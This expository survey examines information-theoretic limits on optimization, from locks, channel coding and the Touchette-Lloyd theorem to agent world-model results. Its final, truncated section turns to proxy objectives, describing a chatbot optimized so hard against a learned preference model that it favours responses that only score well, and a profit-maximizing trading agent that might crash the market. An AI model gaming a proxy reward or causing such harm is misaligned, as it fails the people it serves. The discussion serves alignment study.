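A lock may seem like a contrived example, since most of the world does not respond to passwords. It also erases information by copying a message over whatever was there before, whereas the laws of physics are reversible at small scales. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, the pseudonymous writer dr s (2023) tested whether the conjecture might survive under reversible laws.

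In this model, the world is a string of N bits, and its laws are a sequence of reversible gates. One such gate, the Fredkin gate, swaps two bits if a third bit is 1, so applying it twice restores the original string. Three Fredkin gates make a one-bit lock, which swaps a bit of the action into the target if the password bit matches the guess. The lock also uses up two bits whose values were known beforehand. Those bits end up random to anyone who looks only at them, much as burning fuel releases energy that is hard to reuse.

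Reversibility does not limit the leverage, because a lock can guard a message of any length. But the user must also know the laws. With a suitable four-bit gate, a lock for an M-bit message takes M gates, and in a world of N bits, specifying each gate takes four addresses of log2 N bits. If the world has about a million bits, each address has 20 bits, so the laws behind a lock for 1,000 bits take 80,000 bits to write out, far more than the lock gives its user. However, the gates follow a regular pattern, so a loop can describe them in about 90 bits. dr s compares this to real physics, where the laws are the same everywhere, so a little knowledge of them is useful in many places.

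The advantage shrinks over time if the user doesn't know all the laws. In a world of N bits where a fraction u of the gates is unknown, the number of bits the user can still rely on after t gates falls in proportion to e^(−ut/N). For example, with a million bits and a tenth of the gates unknown, about 37 percent of the bits are still reliable after ten million gates.

A reader of the post objected that a stolen login for a powerful account in an online game is worth little to someone who knows nothing about the game. On this view, the count should include all the thief's earlier knowledge as well as the 40 bits of the login. dr s agreed that the rules matter but doubted that counting them would give a firm theorem, because rules compress well. The post leaves open whether some natural class of laws would exclude locks, or whether locks could arise in such a world without anyone building them.

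### Senders who can see the noise

In communication terms, O is noise that only the sender can see. Shannon solved this problem in 1958 for a sender who learns the noise as it occurs. Lapidoth and Wang (2023), in *State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper*, restate his formula, in which the capacity is the largest possible mutual information I(U;Y) and each value of U is a function that assigns an input to every state of the noise. Wentworth arrived at the same formula by treating the system's whole policy as the input. The staircase light has four policies: keep the switch up, keep it down, always match the upper switch, or always oppose it. Choosing randomly between the last two gives the full 1 bit.

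A sender who sees all the noise in advance can do better. The survey *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information* dates research on this case to 1974, and Sergei Gelfand and Mark Pinsker later found the capacity:

C = max [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)]

Here S is the noise, and U is an auxiliary variable that may depend on it.

Computer memory with faulty cells shows the difference. Suppose a tenth of the cells are stuck, half of them at 0 and half at 1, and the reader doesn't know which. If the writer doesn't know either, the memory can store 0.714 bits per cell. Learning about each fault only on reaching the cell doesn't help, because the writer can't change a stuck cell. A writer who knows all the faults in advance can choose, among many codewords for the same message, one that agrees with the stuck cells. This raises the capacity to 0.9 bits per cell, the same as if the reader also knew where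 the faults were. The faults have an entropy of 0.569 bits per cell, and knowing them adds only 0.186, so the conjecture holds by a wide margin in this case.

For some channels, it is exactly right. Merhav (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems*, describes a theorem by Lapidoth and Marti about Gaussian channels, where the noise is a bell-shaped random number added to the signal. A helper sees the noise and describes it to the sender at a rate of R bits per symbol. If C₀ is the capacity without help, the capacity with help is

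C = C₀ + R

The theorem proves that no scheme can beat the limit and that some scheme reaches it. To reach it, the helper uses all its bits to describe a small part of the noise. With 2 bits per symbol, for example, it can describe every hundredth noise value to 200 bits of precision and ignore the rest. The sender subtracts the described noise in advance, so one symbol in a hundred gets through almost perfectly and carries about 200 additional bits. Merhav shows that this is essentially as good as a second, noiseless line that carries R bits of the message, even though the helper knows nothing about the message.

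The reason is easiest to see with binary noise, which flips some of the signal's digits. The message and the helper's description together determine the signal, so once both are fixed, any uncertainty left in the outcome comes from the noise. A description of R bits can reduce that uncertainty by at most R bits. Since the total entropy of the outcome can't exceed 1 bit per digit, the capacity grows by at most R. This argument fails for a lock because a wrong guess wipes out the message instead of shifting it by an unknown amount.

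Lapidoth and Wang also show that a helper with only two possible signals can give positive capacity to a channel that has zero capacity without help. This holds for any channel that would have positive capacity if both sender and receiver knew its state perfectly. The helper only needs to tell the sender whether one particular favorable state has occurred.

### A limit for a single target

Wentworth's measure concerns a system that might receive any of a huge number of goals. The conjecture does hold for a single fixed target. If the system can see k different signals, its chance of hitting the target is at most k times the best chance of a blind policy. Let a(o) be the action that the sighted policy takes on signal o. Then

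P(hit, sighted) = Σ P(o) P(hit | a(o), o), summed over the k signals

≤ Σ P(hit | always take action a(o))

≤ k × P(hit, best blind policy)

The second line follows because a system that always takes action a(o) hits the target whenever the observing system sees o and hits it, and perhaps in other cases too. Since n bits of observation allow 2^n signals, taking base-2 logarithms shows that they raise the score by at most n bits.

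In the password example, suppose the target is one specific million-bit message. The best blind policy sends that message with a guessed password and succeeds with probability 2^−50. A sighted policy always succeeds, so the gain is exactly 50 bits. The length of the message doesn't matter, because the blind policy can already send the right message and lacks only the password.

Computer scientists had proved a more general version of this bound in the study of quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program reveals about a secret. In 2009, Geoffrey Smith pointed out that a secret's Shannon entropy can be very high even when an attacker has a good chance of guessing it, so he proposed measuring the secret's vulnerability by the probability that the attacker's best single guess is correct. In 2012, Alvim and three colleagues extended this to gain functions, which assign a value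 to each combination of guess and secret. The guess can then represent any action and the secret any state of the environment, with a gain of 1 if the action hits the target and 0 if it misses.

Their main result is known as the miracle theorem. As Alvim and colleagues (2014) summarize it, a quantity called min-capacity limits the leak for every gain function. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes that this quantity has a simple formula:

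min-capacity = log2 Σ (the largest P(o | s) for any state s), summed over the signals o

The formula gives log2 k when observation is perfect, because each term is 1, and less when observation is noisy. Suppose a friend reports the position of the upper switch and is right 90 percent of the time. The min-capacity is log2(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits. Someone who trusts the friend gets the light they want 90 percent of the time instead of 50, a gain of log2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits.

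The bound also can't be improved in general because, as *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes, some combination of secret and gain function always reaches it. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), Issa, Wagner and Kamath derived the same formula by asking how much an observation can improve the chance of guessing any function of the secret.

Mutual information cannot replace min-capacity here. The friend's report carries only 0.53 bits of mutual information but raises the chance of success by 0.85 bits. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a clerk reveals the whole 50-bit password one time in ten and otherwise says nothing. The mutual information is 5 bits, and the entropy of what the clerk says is about 5.5 bits, but the chance of success rises from 2^−50 to about a tenth, a gain of 46.7 bits. The conjecture is therefore false if it keeps Wentworth's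 H(O), even for a fixed target, unless all the signals are equally likely.

The miracle theorem also requires that gains are never negative. If a correct guess about a coin wins a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar, the best blind policy earns nothing on average, while a policy that sees the coin earns a dollar every time, which is an infinite improvement as a ratio. Utilities, unlike probabilities of hitting a target, have no natural zero, so the bound for utilities depends on where we choose to set zero.

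Smith's and Alvim's baseline differs from that of the tail measure. Yudkowsky compares an outcome with what would happen without any optimization, while the miracle theorem compares it with the best result that a blind policy can achieve. Imagine a panel of 1,024 buttons, of which only the seventh rings a bell. Someone who knows this and presses it scores 10 bits on the tail measure if the baseline is a random press. But a blind policy can also press the seventh button every time, so observation adds nothing. When the target consists of the outcomes at least as good as some threshold, the two approaches fit together:

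log2(sighted chance / baseline chance) = log2(blind chance / baseline chance) + log2(sighted chance / blind chance)

The first term on the right measures how well the system is set up in advance for its environment. This term has no upper bound, but the second is at most log2 k.

The conjecture also holds for random goals if min-capacity replaces mutual information as the measure. The score is then how much the outcome improves an observer's chance of guessing the goal in one try, in bits. The formula is the same as before, with policies in place of states and outcomes in place of signals. By the fixed-target bound, each outcome is at most k times as likely under the best sighted policy as under the best blind one, so the score rises by at most log2 k. For the password, the sighted score is 1,000,000 bits. The blind score is 999,950 bits, because the outcome reveals a million-bit goal with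 probability 2^−50, whereas a guess made without seeing the outcome would succeed with probability 2^−1,000,000. These rare successes barely affect the average that Wentworth's measure takes, which is why the conjecture fails for the lock under that measure.

### Bits lost over a distance

In 2022, Wentworth proved a different limit, on how far an optimizer's influence reaches. He measured the bits of optimization on any part of the world as the KL divergence between that part's distribution with the optimizer and its distribution in some reference case.

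Suppose the optimizer's actions affect one layer of the world, which affects the next, and so on. If the laws that connect the layers are the same with and without the optimizer, the KL divergence between the two cases can't grow from one layer to the next. The joint divergence of two neighboring layers equals the divergence of the first, because the law that leads from the first to the second is the same in both cases. It also equals the divergence of the second layer plus a term that can't be negative, so the second layer's divergence is no larger than the first's.

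For instance, suppose someone sends a 1 down a chain of relays that each flip the bit 10 percent of the time, and the reference is a random bit. The sender's action has a divergence of 1 bit from the reference, which falls to 0.53 bits after one relay, 0.32 after two, and 0.20 after three.

One reader in the discussion imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, so a player can enter 36 million bits in an hour. Any outcome the player can reliably cause must therefore have a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000 under random inputs. Another reader objected that an idle player sends no inputs rather than random ones. If the reference is no input, any key press has an infinite divergence and the limit disappears. A third reader recognized the theorem as a textbook result related to the second law of thermodynamics, and Wentworth accepted this.

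The staircase light seems to contradict the theorem. Someone who sees the upper switch and wants the light on sets the lower switch up half the time and down half the time, exactly as a random person would. The action has a divergence of zero, yet the light has 1 bit. The theorem doesn't apply to the action alone, because the upper switch affects both the action and the light. The first layer has to include everything the optimizer has observed that also affects the outcome. If the actions in the reference case are independent of O, then

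bits on the outcome ≤ bits on the actions + I(A;O)

where I(A;O) is the mutual information between action and observation. Touchette and Lloyd's bound on entropy reduction has a similar information term.

If the reference in the password example is random guesses and random messages, the bits on the actions are the million needed to fix the message, and I(A;O) is 50. The desired message gets through with probability 2^−1,000,050 under the reference, so making that outcome certain takes exactly 1,000,050 bits, and the bound holds with equality. Each bit that the action shares with the observation thus adds at most one bit of outcome, whatever the environment. This result is close to what Wentworth conjectured a year later, but it holds the bits on the actions fixed. The refuted conjecture compares the best sighted policy with the best blind one, and their actions may be completely different.

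### How many questions a search needs

Similar reasoning limits how quickly an algorithm can find the minimum of an unknown function. *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) studies how many replies an algorithm needs to come within ε of the minimum when the function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The algorithm picks a point, receives a possibly noisy reply about the function's height or slope there, and picks the next point.

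The proof chooses N functions so that no point is within ε of the minimum for two of them. An algorithm that works on all of them has in effect identified which of the N functions it faces. If it may fail with probability δ, it needs at least (1 − δ) log2 N − 1 bits of information. No reply can provide more than C bits, the Shannon capacity of the noisy replies, so

number of queries ≥ [(1 − δ) log2 N − 1] / C

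The function |x − θ| on the interval from 0 to 1 has its minimum at an unknown θ, which an algorithm must locate to within 0.0005. Each reply indicates only whether the minimum lies to the left or right. The interval has room for 1,001 minima that are far enough apart. With δ = 0.1 and truthful replies, C is 1 bit and the bound is 8 queries. If a tenth of the replies are wrong, C falls to 0.53 bits and the bound rises to 16.

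The fixed-target bound is tighter when replies are truthful. T replies provide 2^T different signals, and a blind guess is right for at most one function in 1,001. A 90 percent chance of success therefore requires 2^T to be at least 901, which means 10 queries. Repeatedly halving the interval also takes 10 queries, so the bound is exact in this case.

The bound grows in proportion to n log(1/ε) in n dimensions. A method that always queries the center of gravity of the remaining region achieves this rate when the replies are noiseless, but its computations are infeasible in practice. The search takes much longer with Gaussian noise, because a smooth bowl is almost flat near its minimum and the replies there are mostly noise. Raginsky and Rakhlin call this a law of diminishing returns. Halving ε doubles the number of queries for functions with enough curvature, and can quadruple it for functions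 with sharp corners. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps against a noisy slope, matches several of these rates up to a constant factor.

The paper also covers algorithms that must improve steadily as they run. For some very flat functions, its lower bound for these algorithms is higher than for algorithms that can gather information and give an answer only at the end.

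These results are closer to a coding limit than anything proved from the original conjecture. People already have other reasons to minimize functions, and for several classes of functions, known algorithms match the lower bounds. The number log2 N is also the tail score for hitting one of N equally likely targets, so the theorem connects that score to the number of queries needed. But log2 N, like the threshold in the data-rate theorem, measures the difficulty of the task rather than the power of the algorithm. The bound also doesn't include computing time, which is often the main limit on a real search.

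### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks introduced a closely related measure in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If a blind search finds a target with probability p and another search finds it with probability q, the second search has log2(q/p) bits of active information. Their "blind search" is a random draw, so p corresponds to the baseline, not the best blind policy.

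One example in this literature is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that turns random letters into a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 possible characters, a random string matches the line with probability 27^−28, so a program that always finds it has 133 bits of active information. These bits come from the replies to its guesses. If each reply gives the number of correct characters, it has 29 possible values, and by the fixed-target bound any such program needs at least 28 replies.

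Dembski and Marks argue that a good search is itself hard to find. Suppose someone picks a search at random from a collection whose average chance of success is p. At most a share p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would exceed p. If p is 1/1,000, at most one search in 500 can succeed at least half the time. The chance of picking a search with b bits of active information is therefore at most 2^-b. George Montañez proved a similar result in 2017 for a fixed algorithm and a random choice of problem. He also used the same inequality as Raginsky and Rakhlin to show that the amount of information about the target limits the chance of success.

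The dispute is over what follows for biology. Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Marks argue that evolution can succeed only if something supplies active information from outside. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered a similar argument by Dembski in 2007. He argued that averaging over all possible problems treats a genome's fitness as unrelated to that of similar genomes, so changing one letter of DNA would be as disruptive as replacing the whole genome at random, whereas real organisms usually survive a single mutation. Joe Felsenstein and Tom English added in 2015 that most of the "searches" in Dembski and Marks's average don't respond to fitness at all. A population in which fitter organisms leave more offspring already does far better than that average, and ordinary physics makes similar genomes tend to have similar fitness.

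The critics are right about the inference. The p/q bound is correct, but it follows from simple averaging and applies only if something picks the search at random from the collection. The mathematics doesn't show that this happened in nature, and a collection with a higher average would give a weaker bound. Active information depends on a baseline, as the tail measure does, and here the choice of baseline determines whether evolution's success looks surprising.

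## Entropy reduction and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Wentworth's conjecture about observed bits fails because, with a lock, a few bits of observation can yield a million bits of optimization. But a bound of the same form does hold when the aim is to make a system's final state predictable. The oldest version of this bound comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, who studied how regulators such as thermostats keep something steady in a changing environment.

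### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby published the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose that, under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If there are eight disturbances and two responses, the regulator must use one response for at least four disturbances, and these produce at least four different outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take eight responses. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety", and he summed up the law by writing that only variety can destroy variety.

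He also gave a version for entropy. In today's notation, it is

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response)

With eight equally likely disturbances and two responses, the mutual information is at most 1 bit, so the outcome keeps at least 2 of the original 3 bits of entropy. A regulator that picks among eight responses at random removes none of the entropy, because its responses carry no information about the disturbance. Ashby compared this to Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries.

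The assumption about fixed responses leaves out some very effective regulators. A thick wall keeps a room at nearly the same temperature in many kinds of weather without responding to the weather.

### The theorem and its proof

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that covers both the thermostat and the wall. A system starts in a random state X, a policy takes an action A, and the system moves to a state Y that depends on X and A, possibly with some randomness. The theorem is

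H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The left side is the entropy the system loses. B is the largest loss that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, so it depends only on the system. A policy can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B for each bit of information that its action carries about the initial state.

The first proof embeds the system in a larger closed one and uses the fact that a closed system conserves entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a simpler proof that needs no physics:

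1. Consider only the cases in which the policy takes one particular action a. In these cases the initial state has some distribution p(x|a), and the action turns it into p(y|a). A blind policy that always takes a would do exactly the same to a system that started with the distribution p(x|a). By the definition of B, H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.
2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
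3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
4. Adding H(X) − H(X|A), which is the mutual information I(X;A), to both sides gives the theorem.

If every action deterministically maps different initial states to different final states, B is zero and the theorem reduces to Ashby's law. For the wall, B is large and the mutual information is zero.

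B can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to a chaotic system in which every available action moves nearby states apart. If each action at least doubles the width of a small interval of possible states, B is −1 bit, and a controller needs one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. The data-rate theorem gives the same threshold for a linear system whose state doubles at every step.

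### A game with five-bit strings

The tutorial *Proof Explained* tests the theorem on a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should always guess the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 for two of the 32 strings and never 11111, while the other 30 outputs keep their probability of 1/32. The entropy falls from 5 bits to

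(2/32) × log2(32/2) + 30 × (1/32) × log2 32 = 4.94 bits

A player who sees the first bit can copy it and guess 1 for the rest. This guess is right for two of the strings, 01111 and 11111, so three strings now lead to 00000. Seeing more bits allows more matches:

| Bits seen | Strings that lead to 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Information implied by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
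| 0 | 2 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column shows what someone who sees only the input and output strings could infer about the player. It equals the entropy removed minus B, or zero if B is larger. In this game B is 1 bit. A blind player removes that much entropy if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, because guessing 11111 then turns both into 00000.

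The theorem therefore gives no positive lower bound on the player's information until the player sees four of the five bits, and even then the bound is only 1.17 bits out of 4. The first few bits do little to reduce entropy in this game. The first removes only 0.09 bits, while the fifth removes 2.83.

*Proof Explained* gives two ways to get a better estimate. An observer who also records the player's guesses can stop at the second step of the proof and use H(Y|A) in place of H(Y), which raises the estimate for the four-bit player to about 3 bits. But someone who can see the guesses could usually calculate the mutual information directly. The other way is to change the starting distribution. If the computer picks only among the 16 strings that end in 1, the four-bit player always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy. Subtracting B then gives an estimate of 3 bits without seeing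 the guesses.

### When a policy reaches the bound

The bound is exact for a single bit that a controller can leave alone or flip, as with the staircase light. B is zero in this case. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, seeing it gives the controller one bit of information, which lets it remove one bit of entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd show that a controller with an imperfect sensor may remove less entropy than the information it obtains. Suppose the bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the sensor is wrong one time in ten, and the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The action then carries 0.21 bits of information about the bit's initial state. But half of the flips turn a 0 into a 1, so the bit is still 0 nine times out of ten, and the controller has removed no entropy.

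They also prove when a policy avoids such waste. If every action changes the entropy by the same amount, in both blind and sighted use, a policy reaches the bound exactly when the final state is independent of the action taken. H(Y) then equals H(Y|A), so nothing is lost in the third step of the proof. In the example with the bad sensor, a final state of 1 makes it more likely that the controller flipped the bit, so some information remains unused.

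Another of their examples shows how a controller can correct this. A quantity deviates from its target by a normally distributed amount with variance 1, and a sensor measures the deviation with an independent error that also has variance 1. The reading carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that subtracts the whole reading gains nothing, because it replaces the original deviation with the sensor's error, which has the same variance. A controller that subtracts half the reading cuts the variance to 1/2, which lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most that the theorem allows.

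Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what blind control achieves, divided by the information it gathers. Unlike most quantities in these theorems, efficiency describes the controller rather than the difficulty of its task. In the last example, the first controller has an efficiency of 0 and the second an efficiency of 1. In some systems the maximum efficiency isn't 1, so efficiency doesn't always measure the share of possible performance achieved.

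### The blind term and the starting distribution

A variation on the string game shows why. A correct guess still gives 00000, but a wrong one now gives one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the computer picks only between 00001 and 00011, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. A player who sees which one it picked always guesses correctly and reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player guesses correctly at most half the time, leaving an output entropy of 1 + (1/2) log2 31 ≈ 3.48 bits.

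One bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits, so the sighted player's efficiency is 3.48. The theorem still holds, because B is the maximum over all starting distributions. If the computer always picks the same string, a blind player can guess it every time, so B is 0 rather than −2.48 bits. The sighted player removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information, as the theorem permits.

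The theorem thus doesn't limit how much a policy can gain from observation in the situation it actually faces. Wentworth's conjecture concerned this gain, and the answer is the same as for the password, because a wrong guess does damage that a single observation can prevent.

*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) states the inequality with the best blind result from the same starting distribution. The modified game is a counterexample to this form, though the inequality as stated holds for systems in which actions only shift the state. In those systems, if the initial deviation from a target is bell-shaped, each bit of information can at best reduce the mean squared deviation to a quarter of its previous value. The controller that subtracts half its reading achieves this rate, since its reading provides half a bit and it halves the variance.

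B depends on every possible starting distribution, which also makes the theorem weaker evidence about a policy. One unusual distribution can make B large even if it never occurs in practice, as with the choice between 00000 and 11111 in the original game. Searching all the distributions to find B can also be difficult in a complicated system.

### Many steps

The theorem covers a single step, but most control takes many. Applying the inequality at every step and adding the results gives a bound on the total, but it is usually far too loose. Suppose the original string game continues for 31 rounds, with each output becoming the next round's string. Since B is 1 bit per round, the summed bound on the entropy a blind player can remove is 31 bits, although the string has only 5.

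A blind player can remove all 5 bits by guessing each of the 31 nonzero strings once, after which the string must be 00000. Information worth 5 bits to a player with one guess therefore gives no advantage when the player has 31 guesses.

The information term also overcounts, because if a controller observes something once and uses the memory at every later step, the sum includes the same information each time. Bania calls the many-step version "very weak", and adds that a variant comparing the final entropy with the best blind result can fail for some policies, because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action.

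Touchette and Lloyd suggest counting only new information, given the controller's earlier actions. In continuous time, a controller can then remove entropy no faster than the blind rate plus the rate at which it gathers new information. This version also conditions the entropy on the earlier actions, so it measures the uncertainty of someone who knows what the controller has done so far, and a system can be predictable to that person even if it varies widely.

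### Steering toward a goal

A more basic weakness is that low entropy doesn't specify a goal, since a die weighted toward low numbers can be as predictable as one weighted toward high numbers. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, and call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite.

Low entropy is sometimes harmful. A poker player who always raises with a certain hand is easy to exploit, so good play may require choosing randomly among raising, calling and folding.

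In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a counterpart of the theorem for policies that steer outcomes toward a chosen distribution. Let W be the situation that a policy faces, and let the goal specify the desired probabilities of the outcomes in each situation. The loss L of a policy is the average KL divergence D(goal‖achieved) over all situations. If the goal is certain success, the loss is the average of −log of the policy's chance of success. The theorem has the form

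L_blind − L ≤ I(A;W) + c√L

L_blind is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve in the same situations, so it involves no maximum over other starting distributions. The constant c depends on how unpredictable the situation is. The theorem also allows a baseline policy with partial information, in which case only the information that the policy has beyond the baseline's counts.

The proof compares the policy with a "blurred" copy that takes each action as often overall as the policy does but ignores the situation. Averaged over situations, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is I(A;W), and the divergence between their outcomes can't be larger. If the policy meets its goal perfectly, its outcomes have the goal distribution, so the blurred copy's loss is the divergence between the two policies' outcomes, which is at most I(A;W). Since the blurred copy is blind, L_blind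 is also at most I(A;W).

If the policy falls short of the goal, the correction term accounts for the difference between its outcomes and the goal distribution. For k equally likely situations and a blind baseline, the steps of the proof give a constant of about 0.71 ln k + 1.04, with all quantities in nats. A second version of the theorem shows that the correction isn't just the result of a loose estimate in the proof.

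The author's first example concerns the weather. It is equally likely to rain or stay dry, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out suitably equipped. The best blind policy is to flip a coin between the first two actions, which gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Suppose a policy succeeds 99 percent of the time in both kinds of weather, so that its loss is 0.01 nats. The correction is then about 0.15 nats, and the theorem implies that

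I(A;W) ≥ 0.69 − 0.01 − 0.15 = 0.53 nats

or about 0.76 bits. The true minimum for such a policy is 0.92 bits.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no information here. An agent that always stays at home always fails, and because this outcome is certain, the policy removes the weather's full bit of entropy. B is therefore at least 1 bit, while the successful policy removes only 0.92 bits.

The author reads the theorem as a rate-distortion result. Rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, gives the fewest bits needed to describe a message within a permitted level of distortion. In the new theorem, the loss replaces distortion, and the policy's information about its situation replaces the description.

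The comparison is apt because a policy can reach the bound exactly in some tasks. Suppose a machine has three equally likely faults. Restarting it fixes the first and second, and replacing a part fixes the second and third. The best blind policy flips a coin to choose between the two repairs, which works half the time for the first and third faults and always for the second. Its loss is 2/3 of a bit. A technician who sees the fault can restart the machine for the first, replace the part for the third, and flip a coin for the second. This always works, and the action carries exactly 2/3 of a bit of information about the fault. Always restarting the machine for the second fault would work just as well, but the action would then carry 0.92 bits.

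The same construction works whenever each action either always succeeds or always fails in a given situation. The policy uses the best blind policy's probabilities but rules out the actions that fail in the current situation. Perfect success in these tasks requires an amount of information that can be computed from the task, and that amount is also sufficient, as in a coding limit. However, this number measures the task's difficulty, as the threshold in the data-rate theorem does. For the faulty machine, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a slightly weaker bound of 0.58 bits.

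A simple algorithm computes the best blind loss. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeatedly shifts probability toward actions that produce the desired outcomes in situations where the current mixture rarely does. With five actions, the result is within 0.016 nats of the optimum after 100 rounds. The author notes that this is the well-known Richardson–Lucy method, and says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs.

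### What a policy reveals about how its environment works

The mutual information in these theorems covers only the current state. It doesn't include knowledge of what actions do, such as a technician's knowledge of which repair fixes a fault. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which they stated as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy. A deterministic policy doesn't have to model the system, since it can take the same action in every state.

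Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove a stronger result. Their environment has a finite number of states and actions, and a transition probability for each possible move from one state to another under each action. The agent can see the current state and accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent acts on each goal can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

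√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for an action to lead to a certain state at least k times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to do so fewer than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the first to the second when k reaches about 70, the transition probability is about 0.7.

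For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and at most 0.0105 when it can handle 5,001. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the bound for 51 subgoals is 0.007, which is larger than P itself, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasing amounts of experience and extracted a model from each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The models' average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the number of subgoals the agent could handle with little average loss. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the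 full state, and shows that goals made of only two alternatives are enough.

The theorem requires an agent that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what an observer can learn from an agent with a single goal. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state and follows the best deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state. The observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and initially considers all possible values of them equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, the policy carries exactly

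n log2 m bits

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for total, discounted and long-run average reward, apart from one special case with a single time step.

The proof uses a symmetry between actions. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, and the observer considers both environments equally likely. Each of the m^n deterministic policies is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments. Exact ties are too rare to affect the result, so learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to one part in m^n.

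The smallest case has two states, two actions, and a reward for being in the first state. The best action in each state is the one more likely to lead to the first state. Learning which action this is rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities, so the observer gains 1 bit per state. The observer's estimate of the probability that this action leads to the first state rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

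In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues tested, the policy gives 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals very little about them.

The two theorems reach different results for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent sets no useful limit on any transition probability, even if it is optimal for every one-step goal. Harwood and colleagues find the full n log2 m bits for a single step, as long as the agent might start in any state. Both are correct, because a one-step policy reveals which action is better but not how good either one is. For example, the policy would be the same whether the two actions' chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

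The figure of exactly n log2 m bits depends on the observer's initial beliefs. Harwood and colleagues show that it holds whenever relabeling the actions leaves those beliefs unchanged, and that it is the maximum for any other beliefs. For example, someone who already knows that the brake pedal slows a car learns nothing about the pedal from watching a good driver use it. The result covers only optimal policies without memory, in environments where the agent sees the full state. How much information a nearly optimal policy must carry is an open question.

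The figure of n log2 m bits doesn't measure how strongly an agent optimizes. It stays the same even if the best action improves the chance of a reward by only one in a billion. It is also the same for an agent that gets as little reward as possible, since minimizing a reward is equivalent to maximizing its opposite.

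## Bits of optimization applied to an imperfect objective

An optimizer often pursues a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. To make a chatbot helpful, for example, developers may train a second model to predict which responses people will prefer, then optimize the chatbot for the predicted scores. Mild selection for high scores tends to improve the responses, but strong selection can favor responses that score well only because the predictions are wrong. Measuring optimization in bits is useful here because several theorems give a limit on the harm for a given number of bits.

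### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. The abstract of her paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent designed to make money by trading stocks, regardless of whether this crashes the market. If the agent maximizes profit, it might choose a trade that causes a crash.

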